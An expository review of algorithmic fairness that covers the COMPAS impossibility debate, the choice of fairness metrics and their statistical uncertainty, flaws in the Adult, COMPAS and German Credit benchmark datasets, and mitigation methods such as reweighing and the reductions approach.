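
Chouldechova reanalysed the data ProPublica had published on 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, who were scored in 2013 and 2014. She confirmed both sides' findings. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at the disputed cut-offs, but its error rates differed widely between the two groups. This gap persisted at a cut-off of 7, which some critics had preferred because they thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 for "high risk" was too low.

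The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. (How well such records measure actual crime is a separate problem.) With those base rates, if precision and the true positive rate were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, since (0.51/0.49) ÷ (0.39/0.61) ≈ 1.6. The true positive rate was also higher for black defendants, which widened the gap further. Northpointe could have closed the gap only by giving up predictive parity or by building a tool whose high-risk ratings were never wrong.

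ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore both right about the numbers but disagreed about which number measures bias. Northpointe's metric matters most to a judge who wants a rating to mean the same thing for every defendant, while ProPublica's matters most to a defendant who is not going to reoffend and wants to know the chance of being rated high-risk anyway.

Chouldechova illustrates the second concern with a simple case. Suppose judges give everyone with a high-risk rating the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If, to use invented figures, the gap were 20 percentage points and the sentences were one and three years, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve nearly five months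 more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The same gap would mean something different if the court used the score to offer help. Some American federal courts use a risk score, the PCRA, to decide who gets support meant to prevent reoffending, so a high-risk rating may be a benefit there.

### If near-equality is enough

The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues concern exact or nearly exact equality between groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that practitioners rarely need this and may well accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They let the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision each differ between groups by up to a fixed margin, then use a computer to count the combinations of rates that are mathematically possible. Across all the base rates they tried, the number of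 possible combinations rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. They conclude that a margin of 5 points leaves solutions when the groups' base rates differ by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20.

Using accuracy instead of precision, they derive that the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can work is 4m/g − 4m²/g², where m is the margin, g is the difference in base rates, and m is no more than half of g. For a 20-point difference like the bank's, the share is 75% with a 5-point margin and 36% with a 2-point margin.

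Bell and colleagues also tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute from five real datasets. For each combination, they used an optimisation program to search for a list of people that met all three constraints, with 30% of those on the list wrongly selected. The program found such a list for at least some list lengths in 29 of the 32 cases. One of the failures was a Ukrainian language exam where 4% of girls and 11% of boys were in the positive class. In a task about commuting times, the program succeeded for lists of 5% to 55% of the sample, although base rates differed by 21 percentage points between racial groups. It probably succeeded because those rates were closer to 50%.

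These results are weaker than they may sound, because the program knew everyone's true outcome when it chose the list. Bell and colleagues argue correctly that if a suitable list exists, so does a model that would select it, though it may only be one that looks people up by row number. But a bank needs a model that works on applicants whose outcomes it does not know, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find one.

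A margin in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. Suppose the invented bank improves its model, so that it still lends to 48 good borrowers in group A and 32 in group B, but to only 4 and 3 defaulters. Precision is then 92% and 91%, the true positive rates are equal, and the false positive rates are 10% and 5%. The groups differ by no more than 5 points on any of the three measures, yet defaulters in group A are twice as likely to get a loan as those in group B. In the COMPAS case, critics objected to a ratio of about that size. The paper shows that the impossibility theorems are less of an obstacle when models are accurate and base rates are close, but whether the remaining gaps are acceptable depends on whom they affect.

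### What an error rate depends on

Corbett-Davies and Goel make the more basic objection that unequal error rates are often not a sign of unfair treatment. Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%, and its risk estimates are exact. In a northern district, 50 of 100 defendants have a 40% risk and 50 have a 10% risk. In a southern district, 20 have a 40% risk and 80 have a 10% risk. The court treats people with equal risk identically, but it detains 30 of the 75 people in the north who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%, and 12 of the 84 in the south, a rate of 14%.

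The false positive rate averages over everyone above the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on where the court sets the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In their view, the test for discrimination is whether the court holds borderline defendants from each group to the same standard. A higher false positive rate could mean that a group faces a lower cut-off, which would be discrimination, or just that it has a higher base rate.

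The false positive rate can also improve when the decisions do not. Suppose police in the northern district start arresting people for minor drug offences and bring in 100 more defendants, each with a 5% risk of violent reoffending. The court releases all of them. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 18% because the denominator now includes 95 more people who would not reoffend, but nobody is better off. In another example, Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward County data and made the risk scores for black defendants steadily less informative until the two groups' false positive rates matched. The chance that a randomly chosen black reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender fell from 76% to 57%, when guessing would give 50%.

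Enforcing equality also has drawbacks. In the same data, about 21% of black and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If a 25% risk is the best cut-off for society, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own explanation.) The court would then detain some white defendants who should go free and release some higher-risk black defendants, whose victims, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue, would mostly come from their own communities.

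Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single cut-off applied to the most accurate risk estimates available, even if those estimates use protected attributes. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. In the journal version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show that enforcing formal fairness definitions typically leads to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that another policy would do better on every goal the decision-maker has.

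A single cut-off works only if the risk estimates are sound. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest records can overstate the risk of groups that the police watch more closely, and recommend predicting violent offences, where they expect this bias to be smaller. They also accept that separate cut-offs can be justified, for instance when a loan has wider benefits for a poor community.

Defenders of error-rate metrics can reply that the metrics are useful for diagnosis even if nobody should enforce them. Kleinberg and colleagues write that a risk tool clearly must be calibrated, but that "it may still be important to know" that people with the same outcome get different average scores depending on their group. Hardt and colleagues take the same view of their own criterion. Corbett-Davies and Goel reject this use too, because one cannot tell from a gap whether discrimination or a difference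 in risk caused it.

A gap in error rates is poor evidence of discrimination, but the false positive rate does measure how often people in each group who would not have reoffended are jailed. In the northern district this happens to 40% of them, whatever the cause, and a city council might reasonably want to know that before it decides how much pretrial detention to allow. The false positive rate is therefore more useful for showing who is harmed by mistakes than for testing the model, and anyone who reports it should give the base rates next to it.

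### How researchers choose a metric

Since the metrics conflict, a research team has to choose among them, and most teams give little reason for their choice. *How is fairness measured in practice?*, by Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, analyses 312 articles that assess the fairness of a predictive algorithm on real-world data, found by searching three databases for work published from 2015 to March 2025. Of these articles, 75.3% justified their metric only by citing earlier work that had used it, 10.3% gave a plausible argument without evidence, and 4.8% gave evidence that the metric was valid for the case at hand.

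The articles used 144 mathematically distinct metrics, with a median of three per article. About 80% of uses were of metrics calculated from the four basic counts of right and wrong decisions, like those in the bank's table. For two articles, researchers consulted people who apply the algorithm, but no researchers consulted the people about whom it makes predictions. Putman and colleagues warn that having so many metrics to choose from makes it easy to do "fairness washing", where a team computes many metrics and reports only those on which its model does well.

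Citing earlier work can be a reasonable way to justify a metric, because results are easier to compare when papers share one. But it doesn't establish which errors matter in a particular bank or court. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) provide a flowchart for choosing a metric, based on twelve criteria. They did so partly because the European Union's AI Act requires information on how high-risk systems perform for particular groups but defines neither bias nor fairness. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that a team should start from a theory of justice. It uses John Rawls's theory, which pays special attention to the worst off, to derive a metric that tracks the cases that harm applicants most.

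The people involved may prefer other metrics. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose metrics for an AI system, feature by feature, and their preferences differed from common technical practice. Eight wanted to remove the influence of features they considered irrelevant. Five wanted a metric that covered everyone, whereas equal opportunity covers only qualified people. A sample of 26 cannot show what the public thinks, but it suggests that a metric's popularity in research papers is weak evidence that other people favour it.

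### Gaps measured on small groups

Researchers compute each of these metrics from a sample of people, and a different sample from the same population would give a somewhat different result. Hardt and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside. Their metrics depend on only a few numbers, which researchers can estimate very accurately from a large enough sample if the groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced.

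Many samples are too small to measure these gaps precisely. The invented bank, with 100 applicants in each group, found a 12-point gap in selection rates. If those applicants are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 26 points, so the true gap could be zero. The bank's measured gap of zero on equal opportunity is just as uncertain, because that metric uses only the applicants who would repay, 60 in one group and 40 in the other. That result is consistent with a true gap of up to 16 points in either direction. With 1,000 applicants per group, the interval for the gap in selection rates would run from 8 to 16 points.

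The problem grows when researchers combine attributes, for example to examine older black women separately. If the bank split each group by sex and three age bands, it would have about 17 people in each cell. If selection rates were near 50%, two such cells would have to differ by roughly 34 percentage points before the gap could be distinguished from chance.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, criticises the usual practice of comparing a single number with a fixed limit such as 80%. He finds that standard metrics often flag gaps in small combined groups that are mostly noise. In large groups, a fixed limit can miss real gaps that fall just inside it. He proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size, using a conventional significance test for large groups and, for small ones, Bayesian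 inference, which expresses the remaining uncertainty as a range of probabilities. The method also gives the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. A finding of no significant difference does not show that the model is fair, because the group may be too small to reveal a gap below that size.

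## Which datasets are the methods tested on, and what can they show?

Fairness researchers test their methods mainly on a few public datasets, especially three old ones about income, crime and credit. These tests can show that an algorithm changes a metric on a particular dataset. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen in a bank or a court, because all three datasets have serious faults and researchers prepare them inconsistently.

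### The three usual datasets

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops for papers published from 2014 to June 2021 with fairness terms in their titles. They found 558 articles and documented 226 datasets. More than 100 datasets appear only once, while Adult appears in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

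*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) later counted datasets in fairness papers from two 2023 conferences. The table gives both counts.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | US census survey, March 1994 | Court and jail records from Broward County, Florida, on defendants scored in 2013 and 2014 | Loans from a regional bank in southern Germany, 1973 to 1975 |
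| People | 48,842 | 6,172 in a common version | 1,000 |
| Target variable | Income above $50,000 | New arrest within two years | Every instalment paid on time |
| Protected attributes in use | Sex, race, age | Race, sex, age | Sex, age |
| Articles, 2014 to June 2021 | 118 | 81 | 35 |
| Uses in the 2023 sample | 13 | 8 | 4 |

Adult was still the most used dataset in 2023, but folktables, a newer collection, was already second with 10 uses. COMPAS fell from 24.6% of dataset uses in an earlier sample to 12.5%. Part of that fall may be due to sampling, since the 2023 papers covered more kinds of task and data. Researchers still use the old datasets. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) demonstrates its algorithm on COMPAS, and *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) uses all three.

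Fabris and colleagues think these datasets became standard because influential early papers used them. Pedreschi and colleagues used German Credit in 2008, and the earliest fairness paper known to have used Adult followed in 2009. That paper used Adult partly because the dataset records protected attributes.

### Adult and its income cut-off

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted the Adult dataset from a US Census Bureau survey and donated it to a public repository in 1996. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using details such as their job, education and age. The survey was good because trained interviewers collected the answers, people reported their own race and sex, and the Bureau designed the sample to represent the population. But about 7% of the rows have missing values, and people tend to under-report their income in such surveys.

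The larger problem is the $50,000 income cut-off. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the dataset back to the original survey and rebuilt it with exact incomes. The median American income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was more than 76% of all earners, 88% of black earners and 89% of women earned. A model that predicted an income below the cut-off for every woman would therefore be right about 89% of the time. An ordinary model trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall but 91.4% accurate for black people and 92.7% for women, even though models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

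Ding and colleagues then moved the cut-off between $6,000 and about $70,000 and repeated the usual tests. An ordinary model's accuracy and fairness gaps both changed substantially. When they applied three well-known mitigation methods, reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. This is probably because the model selects few people from any group at $50,000, so it needs to change fewer decisions to equalise the rates. At high cut-offs, so few people earn more than the cut-off that the estimates of equal opportunity are too imprecise to compare the methods. When a paper reports a small loss of accuracy on Adult, the result may be partly due to the $50,000 cut-off, which Kohavi and Becker chose in the 1990s.

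### The folktables replacement

To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues built folktables, a software package that turns a much larger census survey into prediction tasks. Its five tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year ago, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, the smallest task covers 620,937 people and the largest 3,236,107. Researchers can select data by state (all 50 and Puerto Rico) and by year (five are available), and can change the income cut-off.

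On the income task, adjusting thresholds to reach demographic parity between black and white people reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A model that met demographic parity in one state could fail it in another. Results varied less over time. Models trained on data from 2014 were slightly less accurate by 2018, while their gaps in selection rates hardly changed. Most fairness papers do not specify which population their results are supposed to hold for, and these experiments suggest that they should.

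Ding and colleagues also conclude that more data and social progress do not necessarily reduce disparities. In the rebuilt Adult data, with 49,531 people, an ordinary model's true positive rate was 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for black people. In the 2018 data, with about 1.6 million people, the rates were 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. The two results are hard to compare because the cut-off stayed at $50,000 while prices and wages rose, and the share of people above it went from about 24% to 37%. The theoretical argument is stronger. In face recognition, the picture contains the right answer, so enough varied training data can bring errors close to zero for everyone. Age, job and education do not fully determine a person's income, so some errors will remain however large the dataset, and error rates will generally differ between groups with different base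 rates.

### German Credit and the missing sex column

German Credit records real lending decisions, but they are half a century old and the sample is artificial. The bank had judged all 1,000 people creditworthy and given them loans, so the data exclude the applicants it refused. The compilers also included extra bad loans to balance the two outcomes.

The documentation has a more embarrassing fault. Sex and marital status share one column, and the original guide assigned each code in it to men only or to women only. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported that one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so the dataset does not show the sex of borrowers with that code. She also found that the guide had reversed the codes for foreign workers, which made it appear that fewer than 5% of a German bank's borrowers were German.

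Grömping's corrected version, South German Credit, fixes the labels but cannot recover the lost information. Many researchers missed the correction. Simson, Fabris and Kern examined 22 papers on German Credit, and 10 of them reported using sex or gender from the data, though some of the 10 may predate Grömping's report. Bantilan's 2018 tutorial does predate it. The tutorial taught newcomers to measure a gap of 7.5 percentage points, but this is not a gap between men and women, because at least one of the two groups contains both.

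### COMPAS and what an arrest record leaves out

ProPublica compiled the COMPAS data to audit one company's risk scores. Its reporters matched court records with jail records and scores by name and date of birth, which caused some mismatches. They published the files so that others could check their work, and researchers then adopted them as a general test for fairness algorithms. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that the data are a poor fit for this purpose.

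A main objection to recidivism datasets is that the target variable records whether police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime. If police watch one group more closely, the gap between crime and arrest differs by group, and a fairness metric computed from these records cannot detect the difference. Suppose that 40 of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and that police arrest 32 of the 40 in group A and 20 of the 40 in group B. A model that flags exactly the people who are later arrested makes no mistakes on this data, so it satisfies equalised odds. Yet it flags 80% of reoffenders in group A and only 50% in group B.

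Predicting only violent crime, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend, may reduce this problem but does not remove it. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the chance that a violent offence led to an arrest still varied by race. The columns used for prediction have a similar weakness, since a count of past arrests also reflects past policing.

The sample has faults of its own. People in jail have little chance of being rearrested, and the files do not clearly show whom the court detained before trial. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year data also contain too many reoffenders. ProPublica dropped people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for two full years, but kept people who had been rearrested however briefly it could follow them. The rates of 51% and 39% in Chouldechova's analysis come from ProPublica's data and are probably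 too high for the same reason.

Some researchers use the data without considering what the columns mean. Bao or a co-author reviewed several conference submissions that treated a high-risk rating as the result a defendant would prefer, only because it carries the "positive" label. An algorithm that treats this rating as an opportunity and equalises access to it may be mathematically sound, but its result has no sensible interpretation for a court.

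### Which people researchers leave out

ProPublica's COMPAS file puts defendants into six racial categories. Simson, Fabris and Kern examined 69 papers that used the file and could work out how 59 of them had handled race. Only one kept all six categories. In 38 papers the researchers discarded some groups, most often everyone who was not black or white, and in 20 they merged groups, for example into "white" and "other". As a result, 53 papers ended up with two groups. None of the papers that changed the categories kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

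Simson, Fabris and Kern suspect that researchers reduce data to two groups largely for convenience, because many algorithms are then easier to design and compare. Small groups also pose a statistical problem, since a gap measured on a handful of people is mostly noise. Merging these groups into "other" gives a larger sample, but the average can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Simson, Fabris and Kern recommend keeping small groups and reporting how uncertain the results for them are.

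Researchers used 36 datasets in 280 experiments across 142 papers. None of the datasets records religion, although all eight of the human rights and anti-discrimination texts that the team consulted protect it. Three record disability, but no experiment used that information.

The racial categories that do appear also need justification. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 full papers from FAccT's first three years (2018 to 2020) that dealt with fairness and mentioned race. Few explained how they had chosen their racial categories, and even fewer defended the choice. Some switched between different ideas of race within a single analysis. The categories often followed American law, but Abdu and colleagues found that the values of academic computer science had shaped them just as much.

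One person coded all 60 papers, and Abdu and colleagues do not claim that the findings apply to other papers. Chien and colleagues found a similar lack of explanation in their larger sample. The choice of definition affects results because race can mean what people call themselves, how a police officer sees them or which option they pick on a form, and a gap measured with one definition may shrink or vanish with another. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) adds that recording race as a single column with a few values makes racial groups look interchangeable, although each has its own history of mistreatment.

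### How preparation changes the ranking

Readers cannot tell from a dataset's name which rows and columns a team used. Simson, Fabris and Kern checked 262 prediction experiments, and for half of them they could not establish with certainty from the paper and its code which columns the model had used. Only 39% of all the experiments came with source code.

Simson, Fabris and Kern tested whether differences in data preparation matter, using Bank Marketing, a Portuguese dataset about which customers agreed to open a savings deposit after a sales call. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways. They used two versions of the file, chose age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and split age at different points. Simson, Fabris and Kern trained 13 models on each of the seven preparations and ranked them twice, once by predictive performance and once by fairness. They then compared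 the rankings across preparations using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The average correlation between versions was 0.75 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness, so knowing which model was fairest in one version was almost no help in predicting which would be fairest in the next. The team calls its fairness measure equalised odds difference, but the formula in the appendix compares only true positive rates. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable, probably because that metric is calculated from everyone in the test data, whereas a true positive rate is calculated from only the few customers who said yes. When the team repeated the test with algorithms designed for fairness, and measured fairness as a ratio of selection rates, the correlations between versions ranged from −0.13 to 0.76.

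The figure of 0.04 partly overstates the problem. A model can treat young and old customers alike and still disadvantage unmarried ones, so there is no reason to expect rankings by age and by marital status to agree. The finding is more worrying where papers use the same protected attribute and differ only in the file or the age split. A claim such as "our method is the fairest on Bank Marketing" means little unless the paper explains how the data were prepared.

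### Forty-four datasets instead of three

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) introduce FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that downloads each one, fills in missing values and splits it for training and testing in the same way every time. They began with 37 datasets from the earlier survey, added folktables, and excluded datasets that were not public, could not be reconstructed or did not suit an ordinary prediction task. They counted different versions of a dataset separately, so the 44 include four versions of German Credit, four of Bank Marketing and ten folktables files. Nearly 60% of the data come from the United States.

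The team combined the datasets with different protected attributes to get 136 test cases. In each case they ran seven mitigation methods and an ordinary model on five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models. Many methods changed the scores by 0.01 or less. Where the effect was larger, fairness often improved while accuracy fell. Some methods tended to rank well, but rankings varied greatly between cases and no method was consistently best.

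Conclusions from a few datasets can therefore mislead. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven methods never came first on either of the two fairness metrics, but on the full collection every method came first in at least one case on at least one metric. This is partly because a method has many more chances to win across 136 cases than across three datasets. But the team also found that features of the data helped to predict how well a method would do. For all seven methods, it mattered how easily a model could predict the protected attribute from the other columns. Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others, and testing on three datasets covers very little of the variation in these features.

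For people who cannot run all 136 cases, the FairGround team selected smaller sets in which the methods' results differ as much as possible. The smallest, with five cases, includes none of the three usual datasets, and a larger one, with 22, leaves out Adult. Some of the algorithms accept only two groups, so the software merged the values of each protected attribute into a majority and a minority. The papers that Simson, Fabris and Kern had criticised a year earlier have the same weakness.

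### The case for benchmarks

Researchers have reasonable arguments for continuing to use the old datasets. If every team tested on private data, nobody could tell whether a better result came from the algorithm or from the data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts Bao and colleagues' criticisms of COMPAS but still uses the dataset, because the paper improves on a method that earlier researchers had tried on it. It presents the result purely as a technical comparison. Fabris and colleagues add that a familiar dataset gives readers some assurance that nobody invented the data to suit the algorithm.

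The other argument is that new data are hard to get. Bao and colleagues, some of whom work in criminal justice, explain that it can take years to win an agency's trust, sign agreements and link its records. Conference authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment that a reviewer wants. Bao and colleagues call leaving out a popular dataset "a dangerous gamble" because reviewers may reject the paper for it. This is testimony from insiders, with no count of rejected papers, but it fits what other researchers say about their own choices. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) acknowledges problems with the three standard datasets but says the researchers still "felt the need to include them".

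Comparability is a good reason to reuse a dataset only if teams use the same version of the data. If two papers use COMPAS but keep different racial groups and columns, their results are hard to compare. FairGround's shared software would help with this more than another dataset would.

### What better data can mend

Researchers can fix several of these faults by varying the income cut-off, using Grömping's corrected labels and applying Barenstein's two-year rule to everyone in COMPAS. Large samples such as those in folktables contain enough people from many small groups to study each group separately. New data from other countries would reduce the bias towards American data, although collecting them takes money and permission.

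The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it is hard to think of an institution that needs to do this. A larger census dataset does not make the task more useful. Ding and colleagues intend folktables for comparing algorithms, and leave the study of actual inequality in income or housing to social scientists.

Other faults arise because institutions can't observe every outcome. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a court sees arrests but not undetected crimes. More records of the same kind won't supply the missing outcomes. Bao and colleagues describe two partial remedies. Researchers can add people's own reports of their offences to the arrest records, which makes the measurement more accurate, or recalculate the results under different assumptions about how many crimes go unrecorded. For papers that only need to test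 an algorithm, they recommend well-designed simulations over COMPAS. Researchers know the true outcomes in a simulation because they created them, so they can check whether a method works when its assumptions hold. They still need evidence from Broward County to find out whether those assumptions hold there.

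## How do the mitigation algorithms work?

A bank that wants to narrow a gap between groups can intervene at three points. Preprocessing changes the records the model learns from, in-processing changes how it learns, and post-processing keeps the finished model but changes its outputs. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications. Of these, 212 use in-processing, 123 use preprocessing and 56 use post-processing, with some using more than one.

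### Reweighing the training data

Suppose the invented bank trains its model on 100 past borrowers from each group, with the same base rates as its applicants (60% and 40%). Reweighing, the method of Kamiran and Calders, gives each record a weight that removes this link between group and repayment. For a person in group s with outcome y, the weight is

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. The bank's 200 borrowers are split evenly between the two groups, and half of all borrowers repaid, so each combination would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the records if group and outcome were unrelated.

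| | People | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 60 | 30% | 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, defaulted | 40 | 20% | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, repaid | 40 | 20% | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, defaulted | 60 | 30% | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted records, the base rate is 50% in both groups and the overall repayment rate is unchanged. The bank then trains an ordinary model in which a mistake on a record with weight 1.25 counts one and a half times as much as a mistake on a record with weight 0.83. After training, the bank no longer needs the weights, and it does not have to know a new applicant's group.

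Weighting the records to balance them does not guarantee that a model will select both groups at the same rate. Suppose the only other column shows whether a borrower has a high income. In group A, 48 of the 60 repayers and 16 of the 40 defaulters are high earners. In group B, 24 of the 40 repayers and 12 of the 60 defaulters are. Before weighting, 72% of high earners and 28% of low earners repaid; after weighting, 70% and 30% did. A model that selects everyone who is more likely than not to repay will pick the high earners either way, so it will select 64% of group A and 36% of group B. The rates differ because the weights remove the link between group and repayment but not the link between group and income.

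Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on balanced data is "likely" to discriminate less. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) tested reweighing on four datasets and found that it often left a substantial gap in selection rates.

Kamiran and Calders offer two alternatives to weights. One, called massaging, changes recorded outcomes. The number of changes needed in each group is the gap in base rates times the product of the group sizes, divided by the total number of people. For the bank, this is 0.2 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10, so it would relabel ten defaulters in group B as repayers and ten repayers in group A as defaulters. A preliminary model picks out borderline cases to relabel, so that the changes reduce accuracy as little as possible. Massaging makes most sense when the label records a biased human decision, such as whom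 a company hired, and is harder to defend when the label records an event such as a default.

Sampling is the other alternative, for learning algorithms that cannot use weights. The bank duplicates some records and drops others until each of the four combinations has 50. In one variant, it duplicates and drops borderline records first. On Adult, this variant reduced a decision tree's gap in selection rates between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points and lowered its accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

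### Learned fair representations

A more ambitious kind of preprocessing replaces every column of the data. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes, which are artificial people with a value in every column. An applicant's new record might read 70% prototype 1, 20% prototype 2 and 10% prototype 3, with more weight on the prototypes that are closer to the original record. The algorithm moves the prototypes around to minimise

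a · L(group) + b · L(record) + c · L(outcome)

The first term measures how much the two groups differ in their average resemblance to each prototype. The second measures the error in reconstructing the original records from the new ones, and the third measures the error in predicting the outcome from the new records. The numbers a, b and c set how much weight each term gets.

In Zemel and colleagues' scheme, an impartial body would produce the new records, and a lender would then train its own model on them without having to think about fairness. If the first term is zero and the lender's score is a weighted average over the prototypes, both groups get the same average score. Equal averages are a weaker condition than demographic parity. For example, if half of one group scores 40% and half 80%, while everyone in the other group scores 60%, the averages match, but a threshold of 70% selects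 people only from the first group.

*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* offers a stronger assurance by proving that limiting how much information the new records contain about the protected attribute also limits the demographic parity gap of any decision rule that uses them.

### Penalty terms

The simplest in-processing methods add a fairness penalty to the quantity that the model minimises in training, as in the formula L(utility) + λ · L(fairness) from the first section. In an early example from 2011, cited by Zemel and colleagues, Kamishima and colleagues added such a penalty to logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Their penalty was based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent.

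Fairness metrics are difficult to penalise directly. Most training procedures improve a model through many tiny adjustments, but a selection rate changes only when an adjustment moves someone across the threshold. Researchers therefore often penalise a smoother measure, such as the difference in average scores between groups, but a model can do well on this substitute and still select the groups at different rates.

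Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that part of the difficulty is inherent in the task. They consider linear models, which score people by a weighted sum of their columns. They prove that finding a classifier that performs about as well as the best linear one satisfying equalised odds takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the classifier only has to satisfy equalised odds approximately. The proof assumes that a certain logic problem is hard, which has not been proven.

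Their substitute requires that the score be correlated with the group only as far as the outcome accounts for it. If R is the score, A the group and Y the outcome, the condition is

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A)

For a linear model, this condition is a single linear equation, so a computer can find the best model quickly. If all the variables are jointly normally distributed, the condition is equivalent to equalised odds. A yes-or-no outcome such as default is not normally distributed, so for a bank the condition only approximates equalised odds.

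### The reductions approach

Agarwal and colleagues keep the actual metric and use ordinary learning algorithms to satisfy it. For demographic parity, their problem is

minimise err(Q) subject to |P(D = 1 | g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g

Here err(Q) is the share of wrong decisions by a classifier Q, and ε is a small tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because exact equality on a sample is often impossible. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, one group has two positive cases and the other has three. The true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates can match only at 0 and 1.

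Agarwal and colleagues then combine the error and the constraints in a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ × vₖ(Q)

Each vₖ is the amount by which the classifier exceeds one of the limits, and is negative if the classifier stays within it. Each λₖ is the penalty for exceeding that limit. The upper and lower limits on how many are selected in group A have separate penalties.

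The algorithm treats this expression as a game between two players. A learner chooses the classifier and wants L to be small, and an opponent chooses the penalties, up to a fixed total, and wants L to be large. The opponent gains by raising the penalty on any limit that the learner exceeds. The game proceeds in rounds:

1. At the start all penalties are equal and cancel out, so the learner trains an ordinary model.
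2. The opponent measures the gaps and shifts penalty towards the limits that the model exceeds most.
3. The learner trains a new model that takes these penalties into account.
4. The two repeat this until neither could gain more than a small amount by changing their average choice.

The third step needs no special learning algorithm, because the penalties translate into a loss for each decision. The invented bank selects 56% of group A, which is too many, and 44% of group B, which is too few. Suppose the opponent puts a penalty of 0.1 on each of these two violations. In the formula of Agarwal and colleagues, selecting anyone in group A then adds 0.2 to the loss, and selecting anyone in group B subtracts 0.2, on a scale where an ordinary mistake adds 1. If the model has group membership as an input and estimates risk accurately, the rule with the lowest expected loss selects people whose chance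 of repaying is above 60% in group A and above 40% in group B. Without the penalties, both cut-offs would be 50%. A model without group membership as an input has to shift its decisions through other columns, such as income.

Any algorithm that accepts weighted records can train on these costs, just as it can train on reweighing's weights. Agarwal and colleagues note that reweighing's weights are among those that a version of their search can reach when the metric is equalised odds. Reweighing computes its weights once from the data, while the reductions approach checks the decisions after every round and changes the weights if a gap remains.

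The result is a collection of models, one from each round, and the bank picks one at random for each decision. Suppose one model selects 10 percentage points more of group A than of group B, and another selects 5 points more of group B. If the bank uses the first for a third of its decisions and the second for two thirds, the expected gap is zero. But two identical applicants can get different answers. An institution that finds this unacceptable can instead train one model for each of a grid of fixed penalties and keep the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups, this means varying one number for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, it means varying three for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation to be practical.

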